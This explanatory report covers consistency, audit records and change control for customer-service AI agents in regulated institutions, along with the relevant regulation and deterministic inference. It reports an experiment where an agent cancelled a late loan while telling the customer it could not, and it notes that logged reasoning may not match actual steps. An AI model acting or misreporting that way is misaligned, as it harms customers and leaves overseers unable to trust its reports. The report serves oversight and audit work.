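# Consistency, Auditability and Control over Time for Conversational AI Agents in Regulated Institutions

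## How a deployed conversational agent is built and what can change

A conversational agent is a language model and surrounding software that together talk with customers and may look up or change their records. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use such agents for work that staff or simpler programs used to do, such as explaining a product, replacing a lost card, changing an address or taking a complaint. These institutions must follow rules about how they treat people, and a regulator, a court or an unhappy customer can ask them to account for a single case months later.

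*Consistency* means that similar requests get similar treatment. *Auditability* means that enough trustworthy evidence survives to establish later what the agent did and which configuration and rules applied. *Control over time* means that the institution decides which changes take effect, notices those it did not choose, and can undo or stop them. All three are harder to secure with a language model than with ordinary software, partly because of how the model produces text and partly because many people, inside and outside the institution, can alter how the agent behaves.

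### One request, followed through

Suppose a customer writes to a bank's assistant on 18 March: "I signed a personal loan on 3 March and I want to cancel it." The bank lets borrowers withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days. Fifteen have passed, so the assistant should decline. This case comes from *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), an experiment on a simulated retail bank. Its test customers ask to cancel loans signed 5, 13, 14, 15 and 30 days earlier, and a mortgage signed 6 days earlier, which the assistant may never cancel. The customers give calendar dates, so the agent has to calculate how many days have passed.

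The message goes first to the *harness*, the software around the model that controls what input it receives, which tools it can call and what checks its actions. The harness assembles one long text, which is all the model has to work from besides its training. The text begins with the bank's *instructions*, which set out the assistant's role, its tone and what it must never do. Today's date must also be in the text because the model has no calendar, and Huyut's instructions include it.

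The rule comes next. Huyut's bank has an operations manual of 1,746 words in forty sections, short enough to paste in whole. In one variant of the experiment, the model instead has to search for the rule and gets the two sections that share the most keywords with its query. Fetching relevant passages is called *retrieval*, and larger institutions have little choice but to use it. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses a test bank with 698 documents on products, procedures and internal protocols, and a typical task depends on about 19 of them. If the search returns the section on early repayment but misses the one on withdrawal, the model writes its answer without seeing the 14-day rule.

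To settle the case, the agent also needs the signing date, which is stored separately from the rule. In the bank that Shi and colleagues built, the rules are in documents, but the accounts are in a database that the agent can reach only through *tools*. A tool is a function that the harness makes available to the model. The model writes the function's name and the details the function needs, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the text. Here, a lookup returns a consumer loan signed on 3 March, in the name of a customer whose identity the bank has verified.

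The model then produces its output, which may be a message, a further tool call, or both. Here it should refuse and give a reason. It would be wrong to call `process_withdrawal`, Huyut's name for the tool that cancels the loan. Nothing in the simulated bank would stop that call. A real harness might check the call first, for example with a few lines of code that recompute the dates or a second model that reviews each action. Processing the late withdrawal would be a *violation*, which is an action or statement that the institution's rules forbid, or the omission of a step they require. Turning away the customer who signed 13 days ago would be an *over-refusal*, which is a failure to do something that the rules permit or require.

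Last, the agent replies to the customer. Two records can now exist, a *transcript* of the messages and an *action log* of the tool calls and what they changed. These records can disagree. Huyut found conversations in which the agent executed a late withdrawal and then told the customer that it could not process one. In one variant, the model wrote its list of actions before its message. Some messages corrected the date calculation halfway through, but the list already contained the cancellation.

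An agent's *configuration* is everything that shapes its behaviour at a given moment: model version, instructions, documents, tools, permissions, settings and checks. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a fictional mortgage assistant, BankGPT, in much these terms. Its engineers retrain a purchased model on the bank's transcripts, write prompt templates (instructions with blanks for the details of each case), choose settings for the length and variety of answers, connect the product catalogue and add filters for unsuitable content. When a customer later complains of bad advice, investigators need to know which of these were in use when the advice was given, but that information is spread across configuration files, software logs and e-mail.

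### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token according to them, which is called *sampling*, and adds it to the text before the next step. The model cannot go back and delete a token, so it can only correct a mistake later in the text, as it did in the self-correcting message.

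*Temperature* is a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

Suppose the reply has reached "You" and the model can continue with only two tokens, "cannot" with a score of 2 and "can" with a score of 0. At temperature 1, it picks "cannot" 88% of the time. At 0.5 that rises to 98%, and at 2 it falls to 73%. Since each later token depends on the ones before it, a single draw can turn a refusal into an approval. If the agent approved 2% of late requests to cancel a loan, a bank that received 5,000 of them a year would cancel about 100 loans for customers no different from the 4,900 it refused.

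At temperature 0 the software takes the highest-scoring token, which in theory should produce the same output every time. In practice, hosted models can return different text under identical settings because of how the provider's machines carry out the arithmetic, although the model maker Cohere tells developers in *Temperature* that this setting "will always yield the same output". Temperature 0 also does not make an answer right, so if "can" has the higher score, every late customer gets the loan cancelled.

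Developers can also fix the *seed*, the number that starts the random draws, so that a repeated request uses the same draws. Cohere warns that model updates may undo this over the long term.

Some institutions can no longer use the temperature setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it unless they turn off the model's reasoning, the intermediate working it does before it answers. GPT-6 Astra does not allow reasoning to be turned off. On the reselling platform OpenRouter, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A bank's approved configuration could therefore include "temperature 0" without it having any effect.

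### Four senses of consistency

"The assistant is consistent" can mean at least four things, and a test of one may reveal little about the others.

| Sense | What stays the same in the request | What should match in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The message, the account and the configuration | The reply, word for word |
| Decision | The message, the account and the configuration | What the agent grants, refuses or does, however the reply reads |
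| Facts | The account and the request, in different words | The decision |
| Treatment across customers | Everything about two customers that the rule counts | The decision, and the help that goes with it |

If an agent refuses the late customer's request to cancel three times in different words, its decisions are consistent but its wording is not, and few people would mind. It is worse if the agent refuses whenever the customer writes "signed on 3 March" but cancels whenever the customer writes "about two weeks ago". Repeating either message a hundred times would produce the same decision each time, so the fault appears only when the message is reworded.

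An agent can treat customers unequally even when it gives them the same decision. Under EU Directive 2023/2225, a borrower who has missed the withdrawal window may still repay early at any time and pay less for the credit. The agent might refuse two late withdrawal requests but mention this option to only one of the customers. The harness may also add a customer's past dealings with the bank to the model's input, as one of Huyut's variants does with eighty harmless entries, so that the model receives quite different text for two customers with identical loans.

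An agent can have all four and still be wrong. Under Article 26 of the same directive, the 14 days start at signing or, if later, on the day the borrower receives the contract terms and the required information. Suppose a second customer also signed on 3 March but received the papers on 6 March. If the count begins the following day, as it does in Huyut's manual, the first customer's window closed on 17 March and the second customer's runs to 20 March. An agent that always counts from signing would give both customers the same polite refusal on 18 March, and the second refusal would be wrong.

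This can happen even if the model is not at fault. The bank's manual may leave out the exception, or its database may have no field for the date the papers arrived. The directive also covers other cases. If the papers never arrive, the right to withdraw lapses 12 months and 14 days after signing, but this limit does not apply if the bank also failed to inform the customer of that right. If the loan paid for goods that the buyer may return for a full refund over a longer period, the withdrawal period is extended to match. So the agent cannot settle a case from "signed 15 days ago" without several other lookups, and whether two customers count as alike depends on facts it may never have seen.

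### What can change after launch

A bank that got all this right at launch would still face changes from several sources. *Drift* is any change in the agent's behaviour over time, whatever its cause.

Many institutions use a *hosted model*, which an outside provider runs and they reach over a network. The provider can replace the model, adjust the filters on its inputs and outputs, or alter the software that serves it. Institutions usually guard against this by *pinning*, which means requesting a fixed, dated version instead of the latest one. Pinning works only until the provider shuts that version down. OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated or shut down, and promises to notify affected customers by e-mail. A reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on the company's developer forum, lists `gpt-5-2025-08-07` for shutdown on 11 December 2026, with `gpt-5.5` as the recommended replacement.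 That is 16 months after the date in the model's name, and many consumer loans run longer. A bank that faces a complaint in the third year of a loan may have no way to rerun the model that handled the request.

A replacement model may differ in behavior as well as skill. OpenAI's guide describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification and more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads. The company strongly recommends that developers audit those files before they switch. The new model could follow a line in the manual that the old one overlooked. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, which is roughly behavior that conflicts with what its makers or users intend. This monitoring adds a check to the bank's service that the bank did not write.

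The institution itself probably makes the most changes, and may not recognise all of them as changes to the agent. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that a financial institution should treat a new version of the model, the search components, the prompt template, the tool definitions, the guardrails (filters and limits on what the agent may do) or the software that coordinates the steps as a controlled change and retest. Knowledge documents belong on that list too. In the bank that Shi and colleagues built, 51 tools appear only in these documents, and the agent has to read about a tool before it can call it. Rewriting a help article in such a system may add or remove something the agent can do to an account.

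Changes also reach customers unevenly. Ojewale and colleagues describe BankGPT going live behind a *feature flag*, a switch that turns on a new version for only some users. This is a sensible way to limit damage, but it means that two customers with the same loan can get different configurations on the same afternoon. The bank can explain the difference only if it recorded which version each customer was using.

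The law changes on dates that neither the bank nor the provider chooses. The new Consumer Credit Directive replaces the 2008 rules on 20 November 2026, according to *Distance Marketing of Financial Services Directive (EU) 2023/2673*, a page from Malta's consumer authority, the MCCAA. The directive's article on scope, which Lawplayer reproduces, excludes credit agreements that already existed on that day, except that a few provisions still apply to open-ended ones. Loans made on 19 and 21 November therefore fall under different directives. If the bank replaced the old policy document with the new one, the assistant would have the wrong source for older loans, so it needs both documents and a reliable way to choose between them.

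Customers also change, and no release process covers those changes. They may write in another language, bring a product the testers never thought of, or learn from each other which phrases work. Huyut's late customers respond to a refusal by saying that it is only just over the period and asking, "surely you can make an exception?" The rule stays the same, but the model has new text to continue from. An agent's rate of violations can therefore rise even when every part of its configuration is frozen, because more people have started to argue.

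### What scripted chatbots did cheaply

Earlier customer-service chatbots avoided most of these difficulties. A programmer drew a tree of questions and wrote the answers in advance. When a customer pressed "Cancel a loan", the program read the signing date from the database, compared the number of days since then with the 14-day limit, and showed one of two prepared messages. Every customer with a 15-day-old loan got an identical message. The bank could reconstruct a case by running the same version of the script on the same data. The script stayed the same until someone installed a new one, and the old one could be restored just as easily.

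A scripted chatbot could be consistent and auditable and still be wrong. A script that counts a deadline from the date of signing gives the wrong result for a customer whose papers arrived late, just as a model making the same mistake would, though an auditor can find and read the faulty line. Many scripted chatbots also used a trained classifier to guess from the customer's typed text which branch of the script to run. The classifier could choose the wrong branch, but whichever branch it chose then ran as written.

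Scripted chatbots fail when a customer's request falls outside their decision tree. In one task set by Shi and colleagues, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card. Given the card's recent transactions, the policy for that card requires the agent to cancel it instead. A programmer could write a branch for this case, but writing one for every combination of 21 product categories, their exceptions and the ways people describe their problems is impractical. Scripted chatbots therefore usually ended by apologizing and giving the customer a telephone number.

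An agent can combine scripts with a model. Date rules went wrong in all five harnesses that Huyut tried, and Huyut recommends ordinary code inside the harness for arithmetic rules. In the loan case, a short function would take the two possible starting dates, return "open" or "closed", and block `process_withdrawal` when the withdrawal window has closed. The model would still have to work out that the customer is asking to withdraw, and notice when the customer mentions in passing that the contract arrived three days late.

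## What laws and supervisors ask institutions to show

A bank has the same duties to its customer whether a script or a model answers the message. Under consumer law, a borrower still within the withdrawal period has a right to cancel, and the bank is in breach if its agent refuses, even if no law on AI applies.

It is less clear what the bank must be able to show about an agent that handles thousands of such requests. Some of the relevant texts, such as statutes, EU regulations and agency rules, are binding, and a regulator can penalise an institution that ignores them. Others are guidance on what a supervisor considers sound practice, which still shapes what *examiners*, the officials who inspect banks, ask about. Most of what financial supervisors have written specifically about AI agents is guidance, while most of the binding rules are older or more general and never mention agents.

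### US model-risk guidance leaves agents out

American supervisors use the term *model risk* for the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a model that is wrong or misused. From 2011 the standard text on it was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that letter with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

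The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank's assistant can look up a credit score and explain it to the customer, the guidance therefore covers the scoring model but not the assistant. It does not cover scripted chatbots either.

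Under the guidance, developers of a covered model state its purpose and test it. The bank then has it validated, generally before first use, by people with enough expertise and independence to object. Afterwards the bank monitors whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. It also keeps an inventory of its models and adequate documentation. A bank that buys a model may never see the code or the training data, but the agencies still consider it sound practice to validate the product and monitor its results.

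Much of this would suit a conversational agent. Monitoring for changes in clients, for example, would catch a frozen agent breaking more rules because more customers have started to argue. But even where the guidance applies, the agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

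One reading of the exclusion is that it is sensible restraint. On this view, supervisors wrote SR 11-7 for statistical models with measurable errors, and applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty that slowed even careful projects. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts this much and reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the room for innovation. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says regulators judged that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical.

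The American Banker essay takes the other view, that the agencies removed a framework and put nothing in its place. Under SR 11-7 a model had a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. The essay argues that when several agents pass work to one another, errors spread between them and nobody is clearly responsible for the result. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, classed SR 11-7 as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, and infers that the guidance carried full supervisory force whatever its label. That inference goes too far, because the Act's definition of a rule covers some nonbinding statements.

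The footnote supports a position between these readings, since it leaves banks to determine suitable controls for excluded tools through their own risk management and governance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that such tools are not exempt and remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. Examiners seem to have worked on that basis. In June, The Daily Record (2026), citing three unnamed sources, reported that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks about vendors, human oversight, contingency plans and "kill switches" for stopping an AI system. Banks were therefore still supervised, but they had no common standard to meet. Two banks could set very different limits on how often an agent may wrongly refuse a withdrawal, and neither could cite an official text to support its limit.

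The agencies also planned a public request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request was still pending when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared in July.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The attached framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, and it lists customer service among the activities covered. The term "Super Intelligence" comes from an executive order and does not refer to a level of ability. The OCC uses it for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it includes a chatbot that replaces lost cards.

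The framework has sixteen components grouped under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By that measure, an assistant that can call `process_withdrawal` should have stricter controls than one that can only explain the right to withdraw, even if both run on the same model.

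Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the components of the OCC's framework, several of which bear directly on consistency and change. Before launch and after any material change, a bank may document what the agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. The component on performance monitoring covers both average results and rare events that could do serious harm, with thresholds that take account of "expected variability". Monitoring rare events matters because an agent that wrongly cancels one loan in five hundred could look excellent on average. In the component on model risk, the OCC acknowledges that some systems are non-deterministic and that some rely on models which an outside party keeps updating. How much testing a bank does depends on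 how material the use is.

Auditability belongs to the assurance pillar, along with testing, vendor risk and internal audit. The OCC says this pillar is meant to provide evidence that controls continue to work. Such evidence concerns the system as a whole, so a bank could provide it through test results and audit reports and still be unable to explain one refusal on 18 March. The data governance component may cover how long the bank keeps the prompts, outputs and logs needed for that explanation, and the privacy component may require it to minimise or delete them.

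Nearly every verb in Morrison Foerster's summary is deliberately "may" or "could". Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners also should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank would still be foolish to ignore the framework's list of topics, and Morrison Foerster recommends the framework as a guide to what examiners may consider. But because the framework sets no standard that a bank could pass or fail, a bank cannot cite it as proof that its agent is under control.

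About 79% of US banks also answer to state supervisors. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the supervisors' umbrella group published a playbook in September 2026 with questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. The playbook may reach more institutions than the OCC's framework, though many of them are small. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners have usable tools even without new federal rules.

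### Binding American rules on treatment and records

Older American rules have more force. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on grounds such as race, sex or age. Regulation B, which implements it, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit and generally to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months. An agent that takes loan applications falls under both. Neither requires the agent to use the same wording with every applicant, but a lender in a dispute will need to show why one applicant got credit and another did not.

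Securities firms have a stricter record-keeping duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep the communications they send and receive about their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. They can store electronic records in a form that nobody can alter, or in a system with a time-stamped audit trail that lets them re-create the original after a change or deletion.

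If a broker's AI agent discusses a customer's account, the broker must keep the transcript as a communication. That duty does not cover the model version, the instructions or the passages the agent retrieved before it replied. The broker could therefore produce an exact copy of a bad answer without knowing what caused it.

### The EU's logging duties and where they stop

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding and covers records, but its main duties apply to systems it classes as *high-risk*. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 places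 a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

Six months is short compared with the life of a loan, so a bank that keeps logs only for the minimum period will have none left when a late complaint arrives. Article 12 also does not specify which fields most systems must log, so two compliant logs could differ greatly in what an investigator can establish from them. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes that an organisation test itself by picking one real outcome that AI influenced and trying to reconstruct it quickly from checkable records, including what the system received, who reviewed the result and which version was in force. According to the essay, an organisation that does not run such drills can have plenty of documentation that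 is no help with an individual case.

These duties do not yet apply to most high-risk uses. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It did not delay the duty to tell people, unless it is obvious, that they are dealing with an AI system. The Act's transparency obligations have applied since 2 August 2026 (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

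An ordinary customer-service agent will remain outside the high-risk duties even after December 2027, because Annex III lists uses rather than technologies. In finance it covers assessing a person's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. It also covers deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and triaging emergency patients. Explaining a product, replacing a card or processing a loan withdrawal is not on the list. But an assistant can take on a high-risk use without any change to its model, for example if the bank gives it a tool for deciding who may borrow. Similarly, a public agency's chatbot that only explains a benefit would take on a high-risk use if it began deciding who receives it.

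EU financial-sector rules on change are stricter than anything in the American guidance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. Article 9 requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their information systems in a controlled way. It does not mention prompts or language models, but giving new instructions to an agent that can cancel loans almost certainly counts as such a change. Where an outside provider supports a critical or important function, DORA also requires contract terms on audit rights, exit and notice of developments that could materially affect the service. A bank that relies on a hosted model for such a function therefore needs these terms in its contract, and an e-mail announcing a shutdown date is not enough.

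In consumer law, Directive (EU) 2023/2673 on financial services sold at a distance gives customers the right to reach a human when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. It lets a customer who has received a bad answer turn to a person, but it does not make the agent more consistent.

### Britain, Asia and the Financial Stability Board

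The main British text on models is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority that took effect in May 2024. It is aimed at banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. *Agent Risk Management*, a blog essay, calls it a useful parallel to American practice but not a framework for agents. SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than the American guidance does and accepts qualitative outputs, so a language model can fit the definition.

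The binding British rules that matter most to a customer-service agent come from the Financial Conduct Authority. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do. Firms must also check whether some groups of customers get different outcomes from others with the same product, which comes close to a legal requirement to measure treatment across customers. An agent that mentions early repayment to customers who write fluently but omits it for everyone else would be a problem under the Duty, even if every refusal were correct.

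In an August 2024 circular on customer-facing generative AI, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in control of decisions during the early stage of deployment and to let customers opt out where practicable. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover generative AI and agents. They include an inventory of AI uses, an assessment of how material each one is, and controls on testing, monitoring and change. Its December 2024 paper on what it had found at banks listed "reproducibility and auditability" among the subjects of their development standards.

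The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, consulted in 2026 on draft sound practices for AI. The Board cannot issue binding rules, but national supervisors often draw on its work. According to Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the draft calls for version control, rollback where available, repeated testing and monitoring of updates made by providers. Another respondent, 11 AI and Blockchain Development, quotes the draft's warning about "the impracticality of real-time human monitoring of agent decisions" as use grows, which is in tension with the many texts that rely on human oversight.

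The underwriting company found a conflict in the draft's treatment of records. In several places the Board suggests logging a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer, but it concedes in an annex that this reasoning may not reflect the steps the model actually took. The company recommends execution records instead: inputs and outputs, retrieved passages, tool calls with their results, permissions, and human approvals or overrides. The company promotes its own standard for agents and so has an interest in the outcome, but its argument is sound. In the loan case, a log showing that the agent called `process_withdrawal` on day 15 is evidence of a violation, even if the agent's written reasoning explains why it should refuse.

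The same response asks the Board to define "material change", a term on which many duties depend. Its list covers the changes to models, prompts and search that Payzun and colleagues would have banks control, as well as new permissions, customer groups and logging controls. It would let an institution retest only the parts a change affects if the institution can show that the rest is unaffected. That may be hard to show for a language model, since one new line in the instructions can alter answers on unrelated subjects.

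### Pre-approved changes in health care

American medical-device law deals with change more precisely than any of the financial texts. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022 the law has let the manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices describes three parts of the plan: the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

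Suppose a hospital uses an authorised device that sorts patients' descriptions of symptoms by urgency. The plan might allow retraining on new data, provided the updated version catches at least a stated share of urgent cases in a fixed test. If it falls short, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A change of purpose, such as recommending drugs, would be outside the plan.

Most hospital chatbots will never go through this process, because US law excludes software for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, from its definition of a device. The method is still a useful model for a bank, because it makes the institution decide, before anyone sees the new version's results, what may change and what evidence will be enough. It also exposes a weakness of hosted models, since nobody can write a test plan for a change the provider makes without notice.

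Article 43 of the EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so the provider does not have to repeat the assessment for them.

### Whether regulators require identical outputs

None of the official texts discussed here requires a system to give the same output every time the same request is run, though people who sell or build systems for banks often claim that regulators demand this. Several of the texts assume that outputs can vary. SR 26-2, which excludes language models, refers to acceptable ranges of performance. The OCC's framework allows for non-determinism and expected variability, and its introduction mentions consistency only as a benefit of AI, which can help banks serve customers "faster and more consistently".

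References to consistency and reproducibility in official texts need not mean identical replies. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. The level of performance has to stay steady, but a system can be equally accurate in March and September while wording every reply differently. Singapore's "reproducibility" appears beside auditability in a list of development standards. Being able to rebuild a model and check how its makers arrived at it is different from getting the same sentence out of it twice. In Rule 17a-4, re-creation applies to the stored record, so a firm can satisfy the rule without running the model again.

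The closest match to the claim comes from Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation with no regulatory power. Under its standard for AI financial products, outputs should be "consistent, reliable, and reasonably replicable" when different users enter similar prompts, including when their demographic details vary. This allows some variation, and it concerns fair treatment across customers rather than repeated runs of one message. The standard also includes version control and a log of all changes.

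Sometimes the wording itself must stay fixed. EU lenders, for instance, must give borrowers certain information on a standard form before they sign. A bank can meet that duty by having the harness attach the form, so the model never rewrites it.

For decisions, the law can be stricter than a repeatability requirement. If a borrower has a right to withdraw on day 13, every refusal is a breach, even if it occurs only once in a thousand runs. The directive does not stop a bank from cancelling a loan on day 15 as a favour, but doing so breaks the bank's own policy. The legal risk comes from granting the favour unevenly, especially if the difference follows a protected characteristic or leaves one group of customers worse off.

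An institution may still want repeatable outputs because they make tests cheaper and investigations quicker. That is an engineering choice, and it does not guarantee that the institution has met its duties on correct decisions, fair treatment or records.

| Text and its force | Consistency | Records | Change | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2: guidance, excludes generative and agentic AI | Performance within expected ranges | Model inventory and adequate documentation | Review when use or performance changes | Ongoing, including vendor models |
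| OCC, examiner framework: sets no expectations for banks | Allows for expected variability | Documentation and auditability component | Purpose and risk reviewed after material change | Average results and rare, harmful events |
| Regulation B: binding on US lenders | No discrimination on prohibited grounds | Consumer applications, generally 25 months | No specific duty for AI | No specific duty for AI |
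| SEC Rule 17a-4: binding on broker-dealers | No duty | Business communications, at least three years | Unalterable storage or an audit trail of edits | No duty to monitor the agent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses: binding, Annex III duties from 2 December 2027 | Steady accuracy and robustness | Automatic logs, normally at least six months | New assessment after substantial modification | By provider and user |
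| DORA: binding on EU financial firms | No duty on outputs | Record of system changes | Test, approve and verify each change | Of systems and outside providers |
| UK Consumer Duty: binding | Good outcomes, with differences between groups examined | Evidence of outcomes | Act when outcomes are poor | Regular, by customer group |
| Singapore's 2025 proposal: draft guidelines | Fairness controls | Inventory of AI uses | Change controls | Across the life cycle |
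| Financial Stability Board draft, as Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company describes it: not binding | Repeated testing | Includes reasoning logs, which the company disputes | Version control, and rollback where available | Agents' actions and provider updates |
| FDA change plans: optional, binding once authorised | Performance meets limits set in advance | Documented modifications and tests | Pre-approved changes only, unless the FDA reviews again | As the plan provides |

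## What can be guaranteed in principle

An institution may want a stronger guarantee about its agent than good test results. A guarantee that the same request always gets the same reply depends on how computers add numbers. A guarantee that violations stay below a stated rate depends on sampling, and a guarantee that one particular forbidden action cannot happen depends on ordinary code that the model cannot get around.

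### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the scores themselves can change slightly from one run to the next.

The cause is rounding. Computers store fractional numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order still matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

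Computing a token's score involves a great many such sums. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same result, to the last bit, each time. It disputes the common explanation that outputs change because the processor does thousands of calculations in parallel and adds the results in whatever order they finish. The operations a language model needs to produce text can all run without depending on which calculation finishes first, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would produce exactly the same outputs.

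In practice the set of requests keeps changing. To use the hardware efficiently, the server processes requests from different users together in a *batch*. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, divide the work according to the batch size. In a large batch, each processor core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, gives them to different cores and then adds the subtotals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The reply to the customer who wants to cancel a loan can thus depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even though their messages are not part of the model's input for that reply.

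Most of these differences are too small to matter. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and the model then generates the rest of its response from a different starting text.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Each response was 1,000 tokens long. The lab got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so only the wording differed at that point. A test of one prompt on one model cannot show how often a bank's agent would change a decision in this way.

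### The fix and its cost

The remedy is to make the kernels *batch-invariant*, which means they add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, an ordinary kernel processing 1,000 stored entries from earlier in the text might divide them into four equal parts or some other number, depending on how busy the processor is. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the parts instead, so 1,000 entries always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With its new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

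The fix makes the model slower because the kernels can no longer use the quickest method for each batch. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some tuning. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version.

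Repeatable output can also slow the service for other users. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a single request that needed repeatable output forced its whole batch through the slower kernels, and the server's total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why, in January 2026, people used repeatable modes mostly for debugging and verification. By November the slowdown had shrunk, at least in research. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps many of the fast kernels and holds constant only the few batch-dependent values that the software uses to choose between them. On two open-weight models spread over several processors, this method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, while the repeatable modes already built into the serving software took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

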